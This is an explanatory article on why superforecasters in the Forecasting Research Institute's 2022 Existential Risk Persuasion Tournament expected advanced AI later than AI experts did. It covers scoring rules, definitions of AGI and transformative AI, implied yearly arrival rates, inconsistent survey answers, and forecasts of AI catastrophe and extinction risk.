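# Why superforecasters gave more probability to late transformative AI than AI experts did

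## Who are superforecasters and AI experts, and what is a late-AI forecast?

A timeline forecast is a spread of probability over the dates when a stated level of artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, collected such forecasts from two groups in a contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests, gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI". The nine AI experts who answered the same question gave a median of 2046, according to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

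### How someone becomes a superforecaster

The term "superforecaster" comes from an American intelligence forecasting tournament. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, launched it in 2011 in response to a National Academy of Sciences report that had urged systematic tracking of the accuracy of intelligence analysts' forecasts. Five university groups competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, based at the University of Pennsylvania, beat the others two years in a row (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*).

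The project recruited through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, rather than from a cross-section of the public. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political-knowledge tests. Almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. They then estimated the probability of events, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011, or whether the price of Brent crude oil would pass $115 a barrel by a given date. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 such events.

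Each season lasted about nine months and had over 100 questions. At the end, the organisers ranked everyone by accuracy scores, or by earnings for those who traded in the project's prediction markets, without considering credentials. They then selected the top 2%. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes this procedure and recommends it to anyone with the resources to copy it.

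The top 2% of a large field of forecasters will include some people who were merely lucky, and their luck should fade the next season. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the forecasters chosen this way stayed highly accurate for two further years, over hundreds of questions. That is good evidence of real skill, but teamwork may explain some of their continued accuracy. The organisers had put them into elite teams with one another, and Mellers and colleagues found that people forecast better in teams than alone.

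Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the project, later opened a second route by promoting some of the best performers on its public forecasting site, Good Judgment Open, to superforecaster. Accuracy comes first, but GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* also mentions good comments and collegiality, so this route depends partly on the company's judgement of people. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most superforecasters still come from the original tournament. It is the first paper from LEAP, a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public that FRI has run since 2025. On either route, forecasters build their records mostly on geopolitical questions with answers due in months, which are very different from predicting when a new technology will arrive.

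### What the score rewards

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the sum of the squared differences between the forecaster's probability for each answer and the outcome, where the answer that turned out to be true counts as 1 and the other as 0. If *p* is the probability on "yes", the score is 2(1 − *p*)² when the event happens and 2*p*² when it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

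Suppose a forecaster, Marta, thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says 70%, she scores 0.18 if the event happens and 0.98 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she says 90% to look bold, she scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and her expected score worsens to 0.50. Saying 50% also gives her an expected score of 0.50. She does best by reporting exactly what she believes, whatever that belief is. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper".

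Over a season, such scoring favours people whose 90% forecasts come true about nine times in ten. On Good Judgment Open it also favours people who update promptly, because the site scores a forecast for every day it stands and then averages the daily scores. Nobody can compute a Brier score for a forecast about 2060 until the outcome is known, so the XPT used a substitute rule to pay people on its long-range questions.

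### What "AI expert" can mean

Superforecasters are people who finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament. AI experts are selected differently, since a résumé is enough to identify an expert, whereas skilled forecasters have to show their skill in a setting where forecasts are scored (Atanasov and Himmelstein). How closely expertise and forecasting skill go together is an empirical question. Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five families, roughly by strength, and subject-matter expertise comes last, behind even general measures of intelligence and thinking style. Mellers and colleagues recall an older and harsher result from Philip Tetlock's study of professionals who, starting in 1988, forecast political events up to five years ahead. These experts often had trouble beating simple statistical models, or chance. That result may not carry over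 to AI, because technical knowledge could matter more for technical questions.

The term also covers people with quite different knowledge. LEAP has four categories of expert. Murphy and colleagues found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated conference papers, and industry staff through their work on leading models or their jobs at well-funded AI companies. The economists came from lists of highly cited authors on AI and technology, a standing panel of prominent economists, and conferences. The policy analysts came from institutions prominent in the debate over AI's development and effects. AI-safety researchers, who study how advanced systems could do harm and how to prevent it, have no separate category, though in many discussions of AI timelines they are the people "AI experts" brings to mind.

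Each kind of expert has a typical weakness. A machine-learning researcher may know one family of algorithms well but have no special insight into the trend of the whole field. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this point against surveys of researchers. A laboratory employee sees systems before the public does, but works for a firm that gains from high expectations. Economists and policy analysts know less about the next model but more about how slowly firms and governments take up new tools, which matters if the question is about AI's effect on the economy. Safety researchers presumably chose their work partly because they already thought powerful AI might come soon enough to need it.

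The forecast attributed to AI experts depends greatly on who counts as one. Around January 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, the leaders of AI companies were talking about artificial general intelligence within two to five years. In a 2023 survey, thousands of published AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that can do every task. Both groups can fairly be called AI experts, but their forecasts were made at different times and about differently worded outcomes.

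### Three names for powerful AI

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, however it works internally. Because "comparable" is hard to check, some surveys instead use an economic test, which is met when world output in a single year exceeds 115% of its highest previous level. This is a high bar, since the world economy normally grows by around 3% a year.

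*Human-level machine intelligence* is a term about ability. In the surveys of AI researchers it refers to the time when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Some of the surveys say "high-level" instead, with the same meaning.)

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but it has no settled definition. In a follow-up survey after the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) took it to mean cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally deep transformation by other means. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a more detailed definition for the April–May 2026 round of LEAP, which leaves out physical work such as plumbing that the earlier one included. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the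 equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

One person can consistently give different dates for these, and either could come first. Hadshar notes, following the AI-timelines researcher Ajeya Cotra, that machines that only complement human workers could transform the world before any machine can do every task, in which case transformative AI would come first. Under the 15% growth test, AGI may well come first, because output cannot grow that fast until people have built power stations, obtained permits and found customers. Between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters answered both questions in FRI's follow-up survey. Their median probability by 2070 was 13% for AGI and 3.8% for transformative AI under the growth test.

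Other discrepancies are harder to explain. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task by 2047, but only about a 20% chance that AI would be able to automate all occupations by 2079. 80,000 Hours objects that an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. Respondents may have imagined a world that keeps human priests even though machines could do the job better, or they may not have thought very hard about the questions. If they didn't think hard, a difference of a few years between two surveys doesn't mean much.

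### Reading a timeline forecast

Suppose Marta now has to say when AGI will arrive, by the 2026 definition. She gives these probabilities:

| By the end of | Chance that AGI has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2035 | 5% |
| 2045 | 20% |
| 2050 | 30% |
| 2055 | 40% |
| 2060 | 50% |
| 2080 | 70% |
| 2100 | 80% |
| 2200 | 95% |

Of the last 5%, she puts 2% on some date after 2200 and 3% on never.

Her median is 2060, meaning she thinks AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. She sees a chance of only about 2% that it arrives in 2060 itself. Her 5th percentile is 2035, meaning she sees a one-in-twenty chance of AGI by then, and her 95th percentile is 2200. A report would write this forecast as "2060 (2035–2200)". Hadshar gives the superforecasters' answer on advanced AI in the same form, as 2060 (2035–2120).

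FRI calculated a group's bracketed range by taking the median of its members' 5th percentiles, then the median of their 50th percentiles, and so on. The range therefore shows how unsure a typical member was, but does not directly measure how much the members disagreed. In LEAP's first three rounds, Murphy and colleagues found that individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation in experts' forecasts and disagreement between experts for 51%.

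The choice of percentile also matters. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 25% chance of machines doing every task by the early 2030s and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone could accurately cite the first number to sound urgent or the second to sound calm.

Forecasts also need updating when nothing happens. If 2035 ends without AGI, Marta must move the 5% she had put on the years up to then to later dates. Her new median is the point where her old table reached 52.5%, around 2062 or 2063, even though she has learned only that AGI has not arrived yet.

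The far end of the table is the most useful part for long-range planning, because work that takes decades to produce results, such as training a new generation of researchers, is more valuable if AI arrives late. Late arrival means arrival after 2050, unless a survey sets another date. Marta gives a 70% probability that AGI will not exist by the end of 2050, made up of 50% for arrival between 2051 and 2100 and 20% for "after 2100 or never". A median alone does not show this late share. Marta could raise "after 2100 or never" from 20% to 40% and still have a median of 2060.

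If Marta put 10% on "never", she would have no 95th percentile, because there would be no date by which she was 95% sure of arrival. If a survey required one without offering "never" as an answer, she could put at most 5% on "never". LEAP's 2026 round avoided this problem by splitting the question. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then the year, supposing that this happens. The median expert answered 80% to the first part and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

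The same procedure applies to Marta's table. She also gives 80% by 2100, and half of that 80% falls by 2055, so she would answer "80%, and 2055 if it happens". Her beliefs haven't changed, but her median now looks five years earlier. The experts' answer can be converted in the other direction. They gave an 80% chance overall and a 50% chance by 2050 if AGI arrives, which multiply to 40% by 2050. The same multiplication gives 60% by 2065, so their even-odds date is between the two, probably in the later 2050s. This estimate is rough because it treats two group medians as if one person had given both. Still, citing 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not leaves out the 20% probability they put on "after 2100 or never".

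## How much later did superforecasters expect advanced AI in 2022?

The fourteen-year gap between the superforecasters' and AI experts' median dates for "advanced AI" comes from a single question in the XPT. A second question, on the probability of AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, shows more clearly where the two groups disagreed. They differed mostly about the decades before 2050, and held fairly similar views about how soon AGI would follow if it had not arrived by then.

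### How the tournament worked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In a recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers described questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, some with answers due in under three years and others in thirty or more. The tournament had 172 questions, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and only some of the participants answered each one. Some of the experts worked on AI, and others on nuclear weapons, disease or threats to human survival in general. A "domain expert" is someone with professional knowledge of the risk in question, so for AI the term covers only the AI specialists.

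Participants went through four stages, forecasting alone at first and later working in teams, where they read one another's reasons and argued. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments. FRI offered prizes for good written reasoning, since one aim was to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

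For dates after 2030, FRI replaced the Brier score with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting other people's forecasts. According to Hadshar, each participant gave their own probability and also guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would answer.

Suppose Marta puts 30% on AGI by 2050 and guesses that the superforecasters' median will be 25% and the experts' 40%. The real medians on one XPT question about AGI by 2050 were 20.5% and 46%, so her guesses would be off by 4.5 and 6 points, and her own 30% would not affect her score. Another forecaster who puts the chance at 60% and assumes that everyone else does too would be off by 39.5 and 14 points and would score much worse.

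Tetlock and two co-authors recommended measures of this kind in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) for subjects where the facts come in too slowly to grade anyone. The hope is that if the other participants have seen the same evidence and are trying to be accurate, the best way to guess their answer is to work out what the evidence supports. This fails if Marta knows the other participants well or if everyone makes the same mistake. Hadshar reports some evidence that people who score well on this measure also do well on short-range questions, but whether that holds over decades is unknown.

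According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI also tried bonus payments for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted the other participants accurately.

### Two questions about powerful AI

The first question asked when there would be a single AI system, trained, tested and publicly known, that met all four of these criteria.

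- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judges do their best to tell the machine from a human.
- It is highly competent at answering questions in many different fields of expertise.
- It is highly competent at programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews, taken from a test collection called APPS.
- It can learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, from no more than the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

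The second question relied on one informed person's judgement instead of a list of tests. It asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists.

Hadshar gives three groups' answers from when the tournament closed in October 2022. The "all experts" column includes the AI domain experts.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
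|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, median date (5th to 95th percentile) | 2060 (2035–2120) | 2046 (2029–2097) | 2046 (2029–2100) |
| Number who answered | 32–34 | 23–24 | 9 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number who answered | 27–32 | 12–15 | 5 |

Most of the experts who answered were not AI specialists, yet the "all experts" medians for 2046 and 2050 are almost the same as the AI specialists' medians. This makes it less likely that the experts expected AI sooner simply because they knew the technology better.

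On the Bostrom question, the superforecasters' median forecast implied a 79.5% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never, compared with 54% for the AI domain experts. Both groups therefore thought in 2022 that AGI would more likely than not be absent in 2050, though the experts put the odds close to even. For arrival after 2100 or never, the figures were about 25% and 13%. The superforecasters' figure was almost twice as large, but they still put about three quarters of their probability on AGI arriving this century.

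Both groups expected advanced AI later than forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On the day the XPT closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for a weaker version of AGI and 2040 for a stronger one. Hadshar judges the XPT's four criteria to be harder than the weaker version and easier than the stronger one, so a comparable Metaculus date would fall between 2028 and 2040. The experts' date of 2046 is at least six years later, and the superforecasters' date of 2060 is at least twenty years later.

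### The implied chance of arrival in each year

Cumulative percentages make it hard to see which years two forecasts disagree about, because a disagreement about the 2020s carries forward into every later date. Converting them into a yearly chance, the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before, makes this easier to see.

If AGI has a constant chance *h* of arriving in any year, given that it hasn't arrived already, the probability that it has not arrived after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The superforecasters gave a 79.5% probability of no AGI by the end of 2050, which was 28 years away. Solving (1 − *h*)²⁸ = 0.795 gives *h* of about 0.8% a year. The same calculation for the AI domain experts, with 0.54 in place of 0.795, gives 2.2% a year.

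For the next fifty years the starting point is a world that has reached 2050 without AGI. The superforecasters' chance of still having none in 2100 is then 0.252 ÷ 0.795, or 32%, which works out at 2.3% a year. The experts' is 0.13 ÷ 0.54, or 24%, which works out at 2.8% a year. The two groups were therefore not far apart about the second half of the century. Using the 2030 answers as well splits the first period in two:

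| Period | Superforecasters, chance per year | AI domain experts, chance per year | Experts' chance as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 0.13% | 1.2% | about 9 |
| 2031–2050 | 1.1% | 2.6% | 2.4 |
| 2051–2100 | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.2 |

The superforecasters' yearly chance was very low at first and later rose towards the experts'. The calculation spreads each group's probability evenly over the years in each period, though neither group claimed that the chance was constant within a period.

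The same rates give a median date for the Bostrom question of roughly 2070 for the superforecasters and 2053 for the experts. The gap of about seventeen years is a little wider than on the advanced-AI question, and both dates are later. Both groups seem to have thought Bostrom's agreement was a harder test than the four criteria.

Superforecasters gave a 25% chance that transformative AI would arrive after 2100 or never, compared with the experts' 13%. Between half and two thirds of that difference comes from their disagreement about the years before 2050. If the superforecasters had agreed with the experts up to 2050 and kept their own yearly chance afterwards, their 25% would fall to 17%, closing about two thirds of the gap. If they had instead kept their own view up to 2050 and used the experts' yearly chance afterwards, it would fall to 19%, closing half. The split between the two periods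 is more even than the yearly chances suggest, because a modest difference in the yearly chance adds up over the fifty years after 2050.

These calculations treat the group medians as if one person had given them, which is risky with five people. The median of five answers is the third highest, and a different person can be third at each date. For example, the expert in the middle for 2050 might have said 46% for that date but only 70% for 2100, which implies a yearly chance of 1.2% after 2050. The expert in the middle for 2100 might have said 30% for 2050 and 87% for 2100, which implies 3.3%. The 2.8% figure would then describe neither expert. It could also shift noticeably if one expert had not taken part.

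The advanced-AI question offers a check because nine domain experts answered it, and its answers are dates instead of probabilities. Up to each group's own median date, the implied yearly chance of advanced AI is 1.8% for superforecasters and 2.8% for experts. Between the median and the 95th percentile, it is 3.8% for superforecasters and 4.2% for experts. Here too, the groups differ more at the start than later. Nine people is still a small sample and may include some of the five, but it would be odd for both questions to produce this pattern by accident.

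### Disagreement inside each group

The typical superforecaster and the typical expert were both very unsure when advanced AI would arrive. The superforecasters' range spans 85 years and the experts' spans 71. Each group's median date, 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts, falls well inside the other group's range.

On two questions, disagreement within each group also changed over the course of the tournament, narrowing among the superforecasters and widening among the AI domain experts. Hadshar measures this disagreement with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of the answers from their average. For the date of advanced AI, it fell by 38% among the superforecasters and rose by 35% among the experts. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among the superforecasters and roughly tripled among the experts, rising by 207%.

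One person could have caused the tripling. If five experts answer 40%, 44%, 46%, 48% and 52%, the standard deviation is 4 points. If only the last of them moves, to 74%, the standard deviation rises to 12 points while the median stays at 46%. Dropouts can also widen the spread without anyone changing their mind. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The narrowing among the superforecasters is better evidence of a real change, because about thirty of them answered each question and most stayed to the end.

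Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, found that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They note that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically and updating on it. They favor the explanation that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk were especially extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones.

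Several participants had a more mundane explanation. In comments on FRI's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten most of what he had read, and described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because the arguments seemed too complicated for written comment threads. These problems probably explain some of the failure, but not why the superforecasters moved closer to one another under the same conditions. Perhaps they found it easier to learn from people who already reasoned as they did.

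### The gap on danger

The groups were further apart on how dangerous AI would be than on when it would arrive. FRI defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000. These were the 2022 medians for the probability of each by 2100, with domain experts on the risk in each row:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
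|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament, because FRI's funders worried that a long public argument about engineered diseases might give someone harmful ideas. The AI figures come from about 30 domain experts, more than answered the timeline questions.

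The experts and superforecasters differ most on AI when the gap is measured in percentage points. The gap is almost ten points for AI catastrophe and four for nuclear weapons. The ratios are closer. On extinction, the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and more than seven times for nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. The experts in this tournament expected more disasters of every kind than the superforecasters did, so some of the gap on AI probably reflects a general difference in how likely the two groups think disasters are.

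The gap between superforecasters' and domain experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe narrows at later dates in relative terms, as does their disagreement about timelines. For catastrophe by 2030, Hadshar gives medians of 0.01% for superforecasters and 0.35% for domain experts, a ratio of 35. For catastrophe by 2050, the medians are 0.73% and 5%, a ratio of about 7, and by 2100 the ratio is below 6.

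Individual superforecasters differed enormously on these questions. Their median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. Yet in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, an FRI analyst reported that one superforecaster had started at 21.9%. The lowest recorded answer was zero, which is hard to defend because nobody can be certain about this. A few very high answers almost entirely determine the standard deviation, which the analyst accepted was a little misleading here, so the medians are safer to use.

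Despite their lower estimate, the superforecasters still favored AI for extra money and researchers. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent threats to humanity, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest single share of each. Asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing yet on prevention, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second in the later survey. Hadshar suggests they may have thought AI safety was short of money in 2022, rather than that AI was the greatest danger overall.

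Reciprocal scoring may support the lower estimates. In both groups, the people who best predicted everyone else's forecasts gave lower risks than their colleagues. The top fifth of the domain experts, only five people, gave a median of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all domain experts. The top fifth of the superforecasters, sixteen people, gave 1.82%, compared with 2.13% for their whole group. If the people who are best at predicting others' forecasts are also best at forecasting the distant future, the experts' 12% is probably too high.

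The superforecasters' better reciprocal scores may not mean that they judged AI better. They beat the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts together for years, so they may simply know one another's habits. Karger and colleagues also found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. A forecaster who makes that mistake will score badly even if AI later proves as dangerous as they feared.

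## How much of the gap comes from the questions and the people chosen?

The fourteen-year gap between the two medians may reflect a real difference in how superforecasters and AI experts see the future, or it may come from the wording of one question or from which nine experts answered it. To check the wording, we can look at other questions about powerful AI that FRI asked the same participants, and to check the choice of people, at similar forecasts that other groups made at about the same time.

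### The same people and four wordings

In the follow-up survey of November 2022 to February 2023, people answered without their teams, and FRI did not pay them for accuracy. The survey asked about AGI, strictly defined as AI that can cheaply replace human labour, and about transformative AI, defined by the growth test. The superforecasters' median probability by 2070 was 13% for AGI and 3.8% for transformative AI, compared with 20% and 15% for the 23 AI domain experts.

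The tournament had no question about 2070, so the first two rows below are estimates from its forecasts for other years, assuming each group's yearly chance stayed constant between the dates it forecast.

| Chance by 2070 | Superforecasters | AI domain experts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that meets the tournament's four criteria (implied) | 66% | 82% | 16 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (implied) | 50% | 69% | 19 |
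| AGI that can replace human labour cheaply (follow-up) | 13% | 20% | 7 |
| World growth above 15% in one year (follow-up) | 3.8% | 15% | 11 |

The superforecasters and experts differ by at most 19 points on any single wording. But between the easiest and hardest wordings, the superforecasters' answers differ by 62 points and the experts' by 67. The question's wording therefore matters more than the forecaster's group when interpreting a forecast such as "20% by 2070".

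Much of this spread is reasonable, since a system could pass all four of the tournament's tests without replacing a single worker, and growth may lag well behind AGI. The drop from 50% to 13% between the second and third rows is harder to account for, since both questions are about AGI. It probably comes from the third row's stricter definition, because Bostrom might well declare that AGI exists before AI could do everybody's job cheaply. Perhaps people also thought less carefully in the follow-up survey, where they had no team to argue with and no prize to win. Dropouts don't explain the drop, because Hadshar found that the superforecasters who took the follow-up survey had given almost the same answers on the Bostrom question as the whole group. The news doesn't explain it either, since OpenAI released ChatGPT during the survey period, which should have raised the estimates if it had any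 effect.

Differences in percentage points look small when both numbers are close to zero, so it also helps to compare odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50% is odds of 1 and 20% is odds of 0.25. The experts' odds were a little over twice the superforecasters' on the two tournament questions, 1.7 times on the follow-up question about AGI, and 4.5 times on the growth question. The experts gave higher odds on every question, so no single question's wording created the gap.

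AI knowledge doesn't seem to have raised the experts' numbers. The 59 experts of all kinds who answered the follow-up question gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2070, while the AI specialists among them gave it 20%.

### Answers that contradict each other

The follow-up survey also covered the chance that world growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2100. The domain experts' median was 5%, but they had given 15% for the same event by 2070. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Experts of all kinds made the same mistake, with 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were 3.8% and 3%, a much smaller inconsistency.

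The median for 2100 can be lower than the median for 2070 only if some people contradicted themselves or different people answered the two questions. Suppose the same people answered both, and each gave a probability for 2100 at least as high as their probability for 2070. If each set of answers is sorted from lowest to highest, every answer in the 2100 list, including the middle one, will be at least as high as the answer in the same position in the 2070 list. Hadshar gives the same number of answers for both questions, so it is much more likely that some people contradicted themselves.

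The questions' labels may have misled the forecasters. FRI presented the 2070 question as one about "transformative AI" and the 2100 question as one about world output. The first label probably makes people think about machines, while the second may make them think about two centuries of economic history, in which growth has never come close to 15%.

The experts' answers on growth by 2100 also depended heavily on who gave them. In the tournament, the median was 25% among the five domain experts who forecast it and later took the survey. The median among the 23 domain experts who answered in the survey was 5%. The superforecasters gave 2.75% in the tournament and 3% in the survey. The gap between the groups was therefore about 22 points in the tournament and 2 points in the survey.

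Both groups were also inconsistent about AGI. About 26% of superforecasters gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within fifty years, meaning by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were about 36% and 61%. The two extra years can't explain these differences. People agree with a statement more easily than they commit to a number, and this seems to have been especially true of the experts.

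These contradictions give a rough idea of how noisy a single answer is. If domain experts can give 15% and 5% to the same event in one sitting, the difference between their 20% and the superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070 is weak evidence by itself. The evidence that the experts expected AI sooner is that their numbers were higher on question after question.

FRI found little or no difference between the two groups on three questions about how well AI would do on benchmarks by 2030, according to a passage quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten. The benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The questions were both short-range and precise, so they can't show whether the short range or the precision led the groups to agree.

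### A date worked out from a model

FRI also estimated the participants' timelines a third way, by putting some of their forecasts into a model that Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model estimates when a developer could afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Cotra started with a range of guesses about how much computation that would take with 2020 methods, based on six comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up. The requirement shrinks each year as algorithms improve, while the amount a developer can buy grows as chips get cheaper and budgets get larger. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of Cotra's range that has become affordable by then.

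The tournament had questions about chip prices, about spending on the largest AI experiment, and about the efficiency of image-recognition software. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares the superforecasters' medians with Cotra's own inputs:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
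| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for the computation needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

At Cotra's starting rates, cheaper chips and bigger budgets together would multiply the computation a developer can buy by ten in about four years, compared with about nine years at the superforecasters' rates. The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms, but this affected the result much less than their forecast of slower growth in spending.

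With the superforecasters' numbers and Cotra's other inputs unchanged, the model gives about a 20% chance that the computation is affordable by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. With Cotra's own inputs, it gives 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. FRI published two different median dates for transformative AI based on the superforecasters' version. Hadshar gives about 2080 in the paper on timelines and about 2090 in the paper on the model. If the yearly chance is steady between 2070 and 2100, the 35% and 60% figures imply even odds in the late 2080s.

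None of these dates is a superforecaster forecast, because the participants never estimated the most important input, how much computation transformative AI needs. Hadshar judges from their comments that they would probably have rejected the model's assumptions. If transformative AI needed less computation than the model assumes, the same forecasts about prices and spending would be compatible with it arriving very soon. When FRI asked the superforecasters directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070, about a ninth of the model's 35%. Cotra expected the model to underestimate the chance of transformative AI in the distant future, because by then someone might have found an entirely different way to build it.

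Even the inputs they did supply don't quite match the ones in Cotra's model. FRI asked for the retail price of chips, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts big companies get. Image-recognition software may also improve faster than general-purpose AI software.

The gap between the groups depends on the model used to turn their forecasts into a date. In Cotra's model, the experts' inputs and the superforecasters' led to similar results. In May 2023 the research organisation Epoch released a model that estimates the computation needed for transformative AI from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI systems improve as developers train them with more computation. When Hadshar put the tournament's forecasts into Epoch's model, the median date for transformative AI was 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and 2052 with those of experts of all kinds. Epoch's default inputs gave 2036.

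### Did earlier estimates pull the answers?

People who have just seen a number tend to give answers close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A reader commenting online on the tournament's results objected that FRI had invited this by listing seven earlier estimates of the danger in its background material on AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. He suspected that the experts had been reluctant to stray far from these numbers, and that superforecasters were better at ignoring them. As evidence that anchoring can be severe, he pointed to FRI's survey of the general public, in which the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when FRI changed the format and the example probabilities.

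Both groups saw the same list of estimates, so it could have created a gap only if it affected them differently, and nobody has shown that it did. It is also unclear whether the list raised or lowered forecasts. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, thought it lowered them because people took the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the alarmist position and didn't want to go above it.

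The list was about danger, but participants could also see published dates. One team's written summary cited a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2059, and an estimate of about 50% by 2060 from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. The superforecasters' median for advanced AI was 2060, and their answers had moved closer together during the tournament, as they would if many people had settled on the same published figure. But the summary also mentioned earlier dates from Cotra and Metaculus, and Hadshar's collection of the arguments contains many other reasons for late dates. FRI had no comparison group without the reading material, so it couldn't measure the material's effect.

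### Were they the right experts?

Only nine AI domain experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the question about Bostrom. Experts disagree so much about AI that the median of a sample this small could easily be far from that of the field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in a 2025 LEAP survey, a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famously hard mathematics problems, by 2040, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

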